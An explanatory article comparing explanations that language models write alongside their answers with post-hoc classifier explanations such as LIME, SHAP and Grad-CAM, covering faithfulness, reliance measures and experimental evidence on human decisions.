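# Explanations that language models write with their answers, compared with post-hoc explanations of classifiers

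## Two ways of explaining a prediction, and how their effect on people is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. For most of the field's history, the model was a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into a few fixed classes, and the explanation came from a second program that probed the trained classifier. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give reasons in fluent prose along with their verdicts, without a second program. Both kinds of output are called explanations, but whether they do the same job depends on where each one comes from and what people decide after reading it.

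### One loan, explained twice

Someone who earns $48,000 a year applies for a loan of $15,000 over 60 months at 17 percent interest. Debts take up 29 percent of the applicant's income, and the lender's credit grade is D3, on a scale from A1 for the safest borrowers to G5. Will the applicant repay in full?

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of model on questions like this, using about 396,000 real loans from the US lending platform LendingClub. The classifier was LightGBM, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, and it was trained on 80 percent of the loans. The LLMs had no training on the task. Each was given a plain list of the applicant's 21 features and told to return a probability of full repayment with a brief explanation. The applicant above and the numbers that follow are fictional, but the format is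 the paper's.

Suppose that both models put the chance of full repayment at 0.61 and the lender turns the application down. For the classifier, a loan officer can run SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that went into it:

| Feature | Effect on the predicted chance of repayment |
|---|---|
| Average prediction, before looking at this applicant | 0.80 |
| Credit grade D3 | −0.11 |
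| 60-month term | −0.05 |
| Debt-to-income ratio of 29 percent | −0.04 |
| Annual income of $48,000 | −0.02 |
| Interest rate of 17 percent | +0.02 |
| The other 16 features together | +0.01 |
| Prediction for this applicant | 0.61 |

The LLM needs no such step because it writes an explanatory paragraph with its 0.61. It might write that the D3 grade and the long term both point to elevated risk, that existing debts leave little room for a setback, and that the payments will be heavy at 17 percent. It might add that a regular income counts in the applicant's favor but does not outweigh these concerns.

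The table is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method computes it from a trained model after the model has made its prediction. Specifically, it is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. The counterpart for images is a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the prediction. The paragraph is a concurrent explanation, meaning natural-language reasons that an LLM generates in the same output as its prediction, before or after the answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, which reports an experiment on how such paragraphs affect people's decisions. They call the LLM's way of explaining "a distinct explanatory paradigm".

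Asking an LLM for reasons can change its answer, because the request is part of the prompt it responds to. Running SHAP on the classifier cannot change the 0.61, which the classifier produced before SHAP started. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that asking for an explanation affects how accurately LLMs predict.

Researchers can also run post-hoc methods on an LLM, as AlMarri and colleagues did, so the difference lies in the explanations rather than the models. SHAP alters the features and measures how the prediction changes, which requires a new query to the LLM for each alteration. Even with a more efficient version of SHAP, they needed about 440 queries to explain the prediction for a single loan, whereas an LLM can write a paragraph of explanation with its answer by generating a few extra words.

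### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

Researchers use "post-hoc" in two senses, and confusing them can reverse the meaning of a finding. In the older sense, a post-hoc explanation comes after the prediction and from outside the model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), which studies models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, uses the term this way. It compares post-hoc methods, which perturb the input and query the model again, with the reasons the LLM writes unaided.

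Other authors call an explanation "post-hoc" only because it was written after the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one LLM, DeepSeek R1, solve science and mathematics problems, then had another, DeepSeek V3, argue that R1's answers were correct. They call V3's argument a post-hoc explanation, although nobody examined R1 to produce it. The survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025) also classes explanations of a finished LLM response as "post-hoc", as opposed to reasons that arise during generation. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), uses the word in both senses.

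Palod and colleagues report that post-hoc explanations persuade people without informing them, but a second LLM wrote those explanations, so the finding is not evidence about SHAP. It is safer to reserve "post-hoc explanation" for the output of a separate method such as SHAP, and to call LLM text an "after-the-answer justification" when the answer was fixed before the text was written, whether the same LLM or another wrote it.

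The distinction between concurrent and post-hoc explanations is still not always clear. Marusich and colleagues told their LLM, GPT-4o, to state its verdict first and then explain it. The explanation is concurrent because it is part of the same output as the prediction, but it also justifies an answer already given. The order is clear for a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model such as R1 generates before its answer. However, users often see only a summary of the trace, and Palod and colleagues suspect that some of the commentary users see was also written after the answer.

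### Why this output, and why believe it

A loan officer who asks "Why 0.61?" may want to know which inputs moved the model's output, or may want grounds for thinking that the applicant will probably default. The SHAP table answers the first question. If the classifier has learned a misleading pattern from its data, a good table will show that the classifier relies on it, but this doesn't make the prediction correct.

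LLM explanations usually address why an answer is correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people use LLM answers to factual questions, states that the supporting details in a response are reasons why the answer is correct, and not necessarily reasons why the model produced it.

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) reproduces an example from Bubeck and colleagues in which an early version of GPT-4 gave inconsistent explanations of its translations. GPT-4 translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with the masculine noun. When the user asked why, it replied that the English sentence leaves the gender open and that Portuguese usually defaults to the masculine. It then listed professions whose default is feminine, including teacher. In a new session, GPT-4 translated "The teacher is here"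 with the masculine noun and again explained that the default is usually masculine. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but they cannot both describe a rule that GPT-4 was following, because the first implies that "teacher" would be feminine.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the way LLMs generate text prevents them from explaining their own outputs. When a user asks an LLM to explain an output, the model produces the explanation by the same process that produced the output, predicting one word-fragment after another. A real account of the first run would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or its internal activations during that run. If the model has no access to those when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Requesting the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the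 answer, but in Sarkar's view the explanation still has no grounding in the mechanism. Sarkar proposes calling such text "exoplanations" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

The argument depends heavily on its "if" condition. We need experiments to find out how much information about its own computation an LLM can draw on, because describing next-word prediction won't settle the question. Sarkar does establish the more modest but still important point that a well-written reason is not by itself evidence about what the model did.

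Sarkar does not conclude that the text is useless. People who ask for an explanation often don't care how the model produced its answer. Someone whose AI tool has just written a spreadsheet formula wants to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and a report on the language model's activations would only distract them. But an LLM can also write a convincing case for a wrong formula.

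### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what caused the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, the standard discussion of these terms, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for conflating the two and suggest that the worst case might be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

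The loan data also contain an example of the opposite case. AlMarri and colleagues found that LightGBM raised its estimate of repayment as the interest rate went up, according to SHAP, while all three of their LLMs lowered theirs. This is why the table above shows +0.02 for the interest rate. That entry looks like a mistake to a loan officer, since lenders charge risky borrowers higher rates. Perhaps the credit grade already accounted for the added risk. If SHAP has measured the classifier correctly, the entry is faithful but implausible, and an LLM paragraph that calls the 17 percent rate a burden will sound more plausible.

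An explanation can help people without being faithful, so its helpfulness is not a test of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights parts of a text to explain its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon prefer the highlights that look sensible and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly doesn't work either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

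Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. Their argument applies to SHAP as much as to the explanations an LLM writes. Liao and Vaughan describe post-hoc explanations in general as approximations of how a model works.

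Plausibility varies with the reader, so a plausibility score depends partly on who gives it. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may impress a layperson but seem like nonsense to a doctor.

### Why ratings cannot stand in for decisions

An explanation may be faithful and plausible and still not change the loan officer's decisions. The measure that matters for an AI adviser is reliance, which is how often a person's final decision follows the AI's prediction. High reliance is good only if the predictions are, so researchers distinguish overreliance, which is following a wrong prediction, from underreliance, which is rejecting a correct one. Marusich and colleagues use the term discernment, which their participants partly lost, for the gap between how often people accept correct predictions and how often they accept wrong ones.

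Some researchers use a stricter test of overreliance, such as the one in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which counts only cases where a person first decides correctly alone, then sees wrong advice and switches. It excludes a loan officer who would have made the same mistake anyway, which seems fair, because nobody can tell whether the advice affected that decision. This test requires every participant to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) object that many real decisions include no such step and that people may cling to their first guess. The looser definition fits more studies, provided that each has a prediction-alone condition, in which a group sees the AI's prediction without any explanation. The difference between this group and the one that also sees an explanation then shows what the explanation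 added.

Many studies instead ask people how much they trust the system or how well they understand it. Schoeffer and colleagues describe trust as an attitude toward a whole system that builds up over time, and reliance as what someone does with a given recommendation. They consider trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a hurried officer may follow a system without trusting it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that a person may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Even an honest, considered rating is a single number, so it cannot show whether the person trusted the correct predictions or the wrong ones.

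Measuring people's understanding is also a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which LLM-written stories about SHAP results greatly improved how well people understood a model's reasoning but had no effect on whether they agreed with the model.

### What accuracy hides

The natural remedy is to count correct decisions. Take a yes-or-no task and let *p* be the share of the AI's predictions that are correct. Let *a* be the share of correct predictions that the person accepts and *w* the share of wrong predictions that the person accepts. There are two ways to end up right: accept a correct prediction, or reject a wrong one, which in a yes-or-no task leaves only the right answer. Schoeffer and colleagues define final accuracy as the sum of these two, which gives

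accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)

Overreliance is *w*, the share of AI errors caught is 1 − *w*, and discernment is *a* − *w*.

Now suppose the AI is right on 80 percent of loans, so *p* = 0.8. Without explanations, officers accept 80 percent of its correct predictions and 40 percent of its wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76. With explanations, they accept 90 percent of the correct predictions and 60 percent of the wrong ones, and their accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80.

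In this trial, explanations raised the officers' accuracy by four points, but the officers now catch 40 percent of the AI's errors, down from 60 percent, and their discernment has dropped from 0.40 to 0.30. They got more decisions right because they agreed more often with the AI, which is usually right. Their accuracy is now 0.80, the same as the AI's alone. A person improves on the AI's accuracy only when the errors they catch outnumber the correct predictions they overturn. Over 1,000 loans, the officers catch 80 errors and overturn 80 correct predictions, so the lender would do equally well without them.

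The result also depends on how often the AI is right, which experimenters choose. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four correct and four incorrect answers, reasoning that misplaced trust is hard to see when an AI is nearly always right. With *p* = 0.5 in the formula and the officers' behavior unchanged, the explanations now lower accuracy from 0.70 to 0.65. Identical reactions to an explanation could therefore produce opposite effects on accuracy in two experiments, so *a* and *w* need to be reported separately.

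## How post-hoc methods explain a finished classifier, and whether that helped its users

The best-known post-hoc methods are LIME and SHAP, used mostly on text and tables, and saliency maps, used on images. They all measure how a classifier's output changes when part of the input or the network changes. Researchers have tested these methods on thousands of people, and the results provide a baseline for judging explanations that LLMs write.

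### LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A classifier may be too complex to summarize as a whole, but near any one input it may behave roughly like a simple formula, which LIME tries to find. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

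One of their examples is a classifier that decides whether an online newsgroup message is about atheism or Christianity. LIME explains the verdict on a single message in four steps:

1. **Perturb the input.** LIME makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. **Query the model.** The classifier returns a probability of "atheism" for every copy.
3. **Weight by closeness.** Copies that still resemble the original message count for more than copies that have lost most of their words.
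4. **Fit a simple model.** LIME fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's probabilities from the presence or absence of a few words. The weights of those words are the explanation.

In symbols, *f* is the classifier, *x* is the original message, *z* is an altered copy and *g* is a candidate formula. LIME picks the *g* that minimizes

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

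Here *z*′ is a string of ones and zeros that records which words the copy kept. The sum *L* measures how far the formula's outputs are from the classifier's, and π(*z*) gives more weight to errors on copies closer to the original message. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. For text, it is infinite if the formula uses more than a chosen number of words and zero otherwise, which keeps the list of words short for the reader.

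The newsgroup classifier labeled 94 percent of its test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, it labeled only 57.3 percent of them correctly.

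A linear formula can't express everything a classifier does. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture. The formula will also fit poorly if the classifier's output changes in complicated ways even among inputs close to the one being explained.

### SHAP divides the prediction among the features

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

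Suppose a loan classifier uses only income and debt. Its average output over all applicants is 0.40. For one applicant, the expected output is 0.70 given the income alone, 0.30 given the debt alone, and 0.50 given both. How much did income contribute? The answer depends on whether income or debt comes first, so SHAP works through both orders and takes the average:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
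|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30 | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +0.25 | −0.15 |

The two SHAP values add up to +0.10, which is exactly the difference between this applicant's 0.50 and the average of 0.40. For any number of features, the value of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

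where *M* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features it is always one half, which gives the averages in the table.

Lundberg and Lee call the exact sum "local accuracy". They also require that a missing feature get zero, and that a feature's assigned value not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME also produces such a sum, but its usual settings for closeness and complexity are rules of thumb that can make it violate local accuracy, the third requirement or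 both.

Calculating exact Shapley values can take a lot of computation. The loan data in the previous section had 21 features, which makes about two million possible sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Kernel SHAP therefore samples some of the sets and fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but with weights that the theory prescribes. For models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm can calculate exact values in reasonable time, according to *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026).

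### Saliency maps by occlusion and by Grad-CAM

Occlusion is the simplest way to make a saliency map. A program covers one patch of the image with gray, runs the classifier again and records how far the score for the predicted class falls. It repeats this for every patch, then colors each one by how far the score fell. LIME works similarly on images, but it grays out random combinations of patches and fits its formula to the results. Running the classifier so many times is slow, and Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, a Google image classifier.

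Grad-CAM is much faster because it uses the network's internal values. When these methods appeared, the standard image classifier was a convolutional network, which contains grids called feature maps that record where certain patterns occur in an image. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last convolutional layer and calculates how much a small increase in each one would raise or lower the class score. It adds up the maps using these effects as weights, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the image as a heatmap. The heatmap looks blurry because the grid is coarse, often 7 or 14 cells wide.

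### Explanations that others can recompute

All these numbers are calculated from a fixed classifier. It always returns the same output for the same input, so an auditor with access to it can recompute a SHAP table from scratch. The auditor can also test a LIME explanation by deleting the words it ranked highest, and if the prediction doesn't change, the explanation was wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could identify the features a classifier uses. They trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews and limited them to at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew in advance which features mattered. LIME found more than 90 percent of them. Such a test is possible because there is a right answer that doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation looks. However, it requires access to the model, which a rejected loan applicant rarely has.

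### Where post-hoc methods fail

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME explanations involve sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Fixing the random numbers makes a run repeatable but no more accurate. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025), in the survey *LLMs for Explainable AI*, describe another kind of instability, in which a slight change to the input significantly alters the explanation but not the prediction. Two applicants with nearly identical files and identical scores could therefore receive different reasons.

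Methods can also give different explanations because they measure slightly different things, and this can happen even between versions of SHAP. Suppose a classifier receives an applicant's credit grade and interest rate but uses only the grade. It outputs 0.90 for a good grade and 0.50 for a poor one, and half of the applicants have each, so the average is 0.70. The lender sets interest rates strictly by grade. An applicant with a poor grade and a high rate gets 0.50, and SHAP has to account for the 0.20 difference from the average.

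Lundberg and Lee define a feature's effect by averaging the classifier's output over cases that share the known values. Everyone with a high rate has a poor grade, so knowing the rate alone lowers the expected output to 0.50. The grade and the rate therefore get −0.10 each, although the classifier never used the rate. To save computation, Lundberg and Lee also allow an approximation that treats features as independent. It pairs the high rate with grades drawn from all applicants, which leaves the expected output at 0.70, so the grade gets −0.20 and the rate gets zero. Both pairs of values sum to −0.20. The approximation better shows which features the classifier uses, because the original definition also gives credit to features that merely carry the same information.

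The independence assumption also creates applicants who don't exist, such as people with poor grades and low rates. A lender could use this to hide a discriminatory rule, by building a classifier that applies that rule to realistic applications and a harmless rule to unrealistic ones. LIME and Kernel SHAP query the classifier mostly with unrealistic applications, so they would largely describe the harmless rule. An auditor who recomputed the explanations would get the same misleading numbers, and would have to compare real applicants to find the discrimination.

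Readers can also misunderstand a correct explanation. In the two-feature example, removing the income information would lower the output from 0.50 to 0.30, a drop of 0.20. Income's SHAP value is +0.25 because it is an average over both orders, but a reader could easily mistake it for the size of that drop. According to Lukassen and colleagues, feature attributions require statistical knowledge that their intended readers typically lack, which is one reason to have LLMs turn them into prose. Experts may be misled too. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much.

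### Judging a model and judging a case

The earliest evidence from users was encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and 10 of the students trusted it to work in the real world. After they saw the image regions that LIME highlighted as the basis for each prediction, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

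The students identified the actual fault, but the study was small and had no comparison group. Every student saw a bad model, so the study cannot show whether the same highlights would also have lowered trust in a good one. In another of the paper's experiments, crowd workers who were not machine-learning experts improved the newsgroup classifier by striking out irrelevant words that LIME had listed. Each improved classifier took three rounds, each done by a different worker, and just under 11 minutes of work in total.

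A loan officer, by contrast, decides one case at a time with a model that someone else has already approved. Several early studies reported that people made such decisions better with explained predictions than alone. Bansal and colleagues examined eight of these results and found that in every one, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1 percent alone and 74.6 percent with an AI's help, but the AI scored 87.0 percent by itself. When the AI is more accurate than they are, people can improve just by agreeing with it more often.

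### Two experiments with a prediction-alone group

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. They assigned 300 people, recruited online, to six groups of 50. Half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, using data from a US risk-scoring system called COMPAS. The rest judged whether a person in census data had a high income. Within each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanations came from anchors, a method related to LIME that gives a rule instead of weights. Each rule lists a few features, and as long as these keep their values, changes to the others will not affect the prediction.

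Everyone made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. On the census task, where the AI was about 84 percent accurate, both groups with AI help did better than the people who worked alone, but those who saw explanations did not differ significantly from those who saw only predictions. On the COMPAS task, where the AI was about 69 percent accurate, none of the three groups differed significantly. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations did not measurably improve their ability to tell the two apart. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help were more accurate than the AI they saw, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-alone group, the census result would have looked like a success for explainable AI.

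An AI that is much better than its users leaves them little to correct, which might be why explanations didn't help on the census task. To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks. In two of them, people decided whether a beer review or a book review was positive, and LIME highlighted the most influential words. The third used logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). No automated method gave reasonable explanations for these, so the researchers adapted written arguments from a preparation book. The comparison group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence as a percentage.

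On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone and the AI scored 84 percent. People who saw the AI's prediction and confidence scored 89 percent, better than the AI alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted answer scored 88 percent. Explanations produced no significant gain on this task or the others.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a trade-off hidden by the averages. In the terms of the previous section, people accepted more of both the correct and the wrong predictions. The LSAT arguments, which are closer to LLM prose than to a SHAP table, had the same effect as the highlights. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people did 5 percent better with highlights than with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suspect that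 the AI's mistakes on this task were so easy to spot that people learned to rely on it less.

Participants still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw highlights picked by a researcher called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence score. The highlights showed evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure, but they did not significantly improve accuracy.

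Other experiments found similar results. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports an experiment in which 328 students screened job applicants with no advice, with AI advice, or with AI advice and a visual explanation meant to expose incorrect recommendations. The explanation did not protect the students from incorrect advice. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone.

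### Mushrooms, circuit boards and X-rays

Some experiments did find a benefit. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (2023), Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues built an artificial forest at an Austrian media art festival and had 328 visitors hunt for mushrooms with a tablet. An app classified each mushroom from a photograph. One group saw only the app's classifications, while the other also saw visual explanations that combined feature attribution with example images. The visitors who saw explanations were better at judging which mushrooms were edible and at deciding which to pick. This replicated the decision results of *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, an online experiment with 410 participants.

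The design does not show whether the heatmap or the examples helped. A follow-up with 501 participants, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, compared Grad-CAM heatmaps, similar images from the data, and explanations based on visual concepts. Similar images generally improved decisions the most, possibly because people can learn about mushrooms from them as well as about the classifier.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), heatmaps with no other explanation helped both factory workers and radiologists do better. The workers inspected electronic products for defects, and the radiologists inspected chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw the same AI score, and one group in each setting also saw a heatmap. Across 9,600 assessments in the factory experiment, workers with heatmaps had a median error rate one fifth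 as high as workers who saw only the score. The radiologists, who made 5,650 assessments, also did better with heatmaps.

These participants were professionals doing their usual work, unlike the crowd workers in most experiments. They could also check the heatmap against the product. If it marks a solder joint, for example, an inspector can look at the joint and see whether it is faulty. People given a rule about a defendant's age and prior offenses can't make a similar check, because the outcome lies in the future. This could explain why heatmaps worked in the factory and rules failed on COMPAS, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

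### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis can show whether the successes or the failures are typical. Meta-analyses in this field report a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found nine usable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. People who saw predictions with explanations did better than people without any AI, with an effect size of 0.59. Their advantage over people who saw the prediction alone was 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. That second estimate rested on only 11 comparisons, and they calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

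*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles. People given explained predictions outperformed people given no support by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people given predictions alone, measured across 7,706 participants, was 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This is statistically significant but tiny. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an advantage of that size would be about one percentage point.

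Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, using criteria such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The advantage was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, which is not significant, in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate drops to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so the meta-analysis does not support the idea that researchers simply tested the wrong kind. The best current estimate is that adding a post-hoc explanation to a prediction improves accuracy on classification tasks very little on average, if at all.

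One response is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. Only 10 had any condition with feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Synergy, the measure used, is how far people with AI help outperform the better of the two working alone. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31. With both explanations and feedback it was 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues describe their result as correlational and call for experiments that vary it.

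Explanations may not have caused that synergy, however. Alufaisan and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both gave participants feedback after every decision, and neither experiment found that showing the AI's output with explanations was significantly better than showing it without them. In Bansal's study, participants who saw explanations achieved synergy, but so did those who saw only a confidence score.

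Post-hoc explanations may be more useful to people who build and repair models, as in Ribeiro's early experiments. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) treats model improvement as a separate purpose, measured by the model's accuracy after someone has used the explanation to change it. It describes a study in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a classifier's training data and retrained it. One group worked from SHAP-based feature importance and decision rules, another from information about data quality, and a third from both. The group with both produced the most accurate models, and the group with only feature importance and rules produced the least accurate.

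## How a language model writes an explanation together with its answer

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction that has already been made. An LLM writes its prediction and its explanation as one continuous text, and their order affects both.

### One token at a time

LLMs write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network processes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. It then picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw that favors probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If *x* is the prompt and *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and so on are the output tokens, the probability of the whole output *z* is

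P(*z* | *x*) = P(*z*₁ | *x*) · P(*z*₂ | *x*, *z*₁) · P(*z*₃ | *x*, *z*₁, *z*₂) · …

*CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark for causal judgment, splits *z* into reasoning tokens and answer tokens to describe a model that reasons before it answers. The split only labels the tokens, since the same network picks both kinds the same way, whether the word is "declined" in the answer or "because" in the explanation.

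### Verdict first or reasons first

Take the loan applicant with the D3 grade again, and let the LLM answer "approve" or "decline" instead of giving a probability. Call the verdict *y* and the explanation *e*. If the verdict comes first, then

P(*y*, *e* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*) · P(*e* | *x*, *y*)

Suppose that "decline" has a probability of 0.55 and "approve" has 0.45. If the model draws "decline", it then writes about the poor grade and the existing debts, and if it draws "approve", it writes about the regular income. Either explanation will fit its verdict, and the model doesn't have to mention that the other verdict was almost as likely. Nothing in the explanation can change the verdict, because the model has already written it. Marusich and colleagues used this order, with the verdict before the explanation.

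If the reasons come first, the formula becomes

P(*e*, *y* | *x*) = P(*e* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *e*)

Now the verdict depends on what the model happened to write before it. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| What the paragraph dwells on | Probability of writing it | Probability of "decline" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit grade and debts | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
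| Regular income | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Total probability of "decline" | | | 0.69 |

The same applicant now has a 69 percent chance of rejection instead of 55 percent. The probabilities differ because an LLM calculates each token from the text before it, and that text depends on whether the verdict or the explanation comes first. The probabilities would have to be equal if both formulas described one fixed distribution over pairs of verdicts and explanations, but an LLM doesn't store such a distribution.

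Writing the reasons first also gives the model more computation before it answers. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) tested LLMs on a task that resembles credit scoring, where the right class depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. When the models learned the task from examples in the prompt, their direct answers were no better than random guesses, but their explanations, which worked through the sum, reached the right class almost every time. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers became as accurate as their explanations. An LLM that learned to score loans from examples in its prompt and gave its answer first would be explaining an answer no better than a random guess.

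### Asking for an explanation changes the prediction

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's choices change when it explains them before or after answering. They had three LLMs play US residents answering survey questions about affordable housing near their homes. Each model answered the same questions in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by the choice. The table shows how often a model's choice with an explanation differed from its choice without one, with 360 comparisons in each cell.

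| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Some of these differences are probably noise, because an LLM that draws its tokens at random can give different answers to the same prompt. The middle column gives a rough estimate of that noise. Writing the reasons first added only nine points to Phi-4's already high figure, but it added 34 to Gemma's. Gemma's answers also dropped by an average of 0.36 points on scales where higher scores meant more support for the housing. The order also affected which considerations a reader would see. Qwen mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often when it explained before choosing than when it explained afterward.

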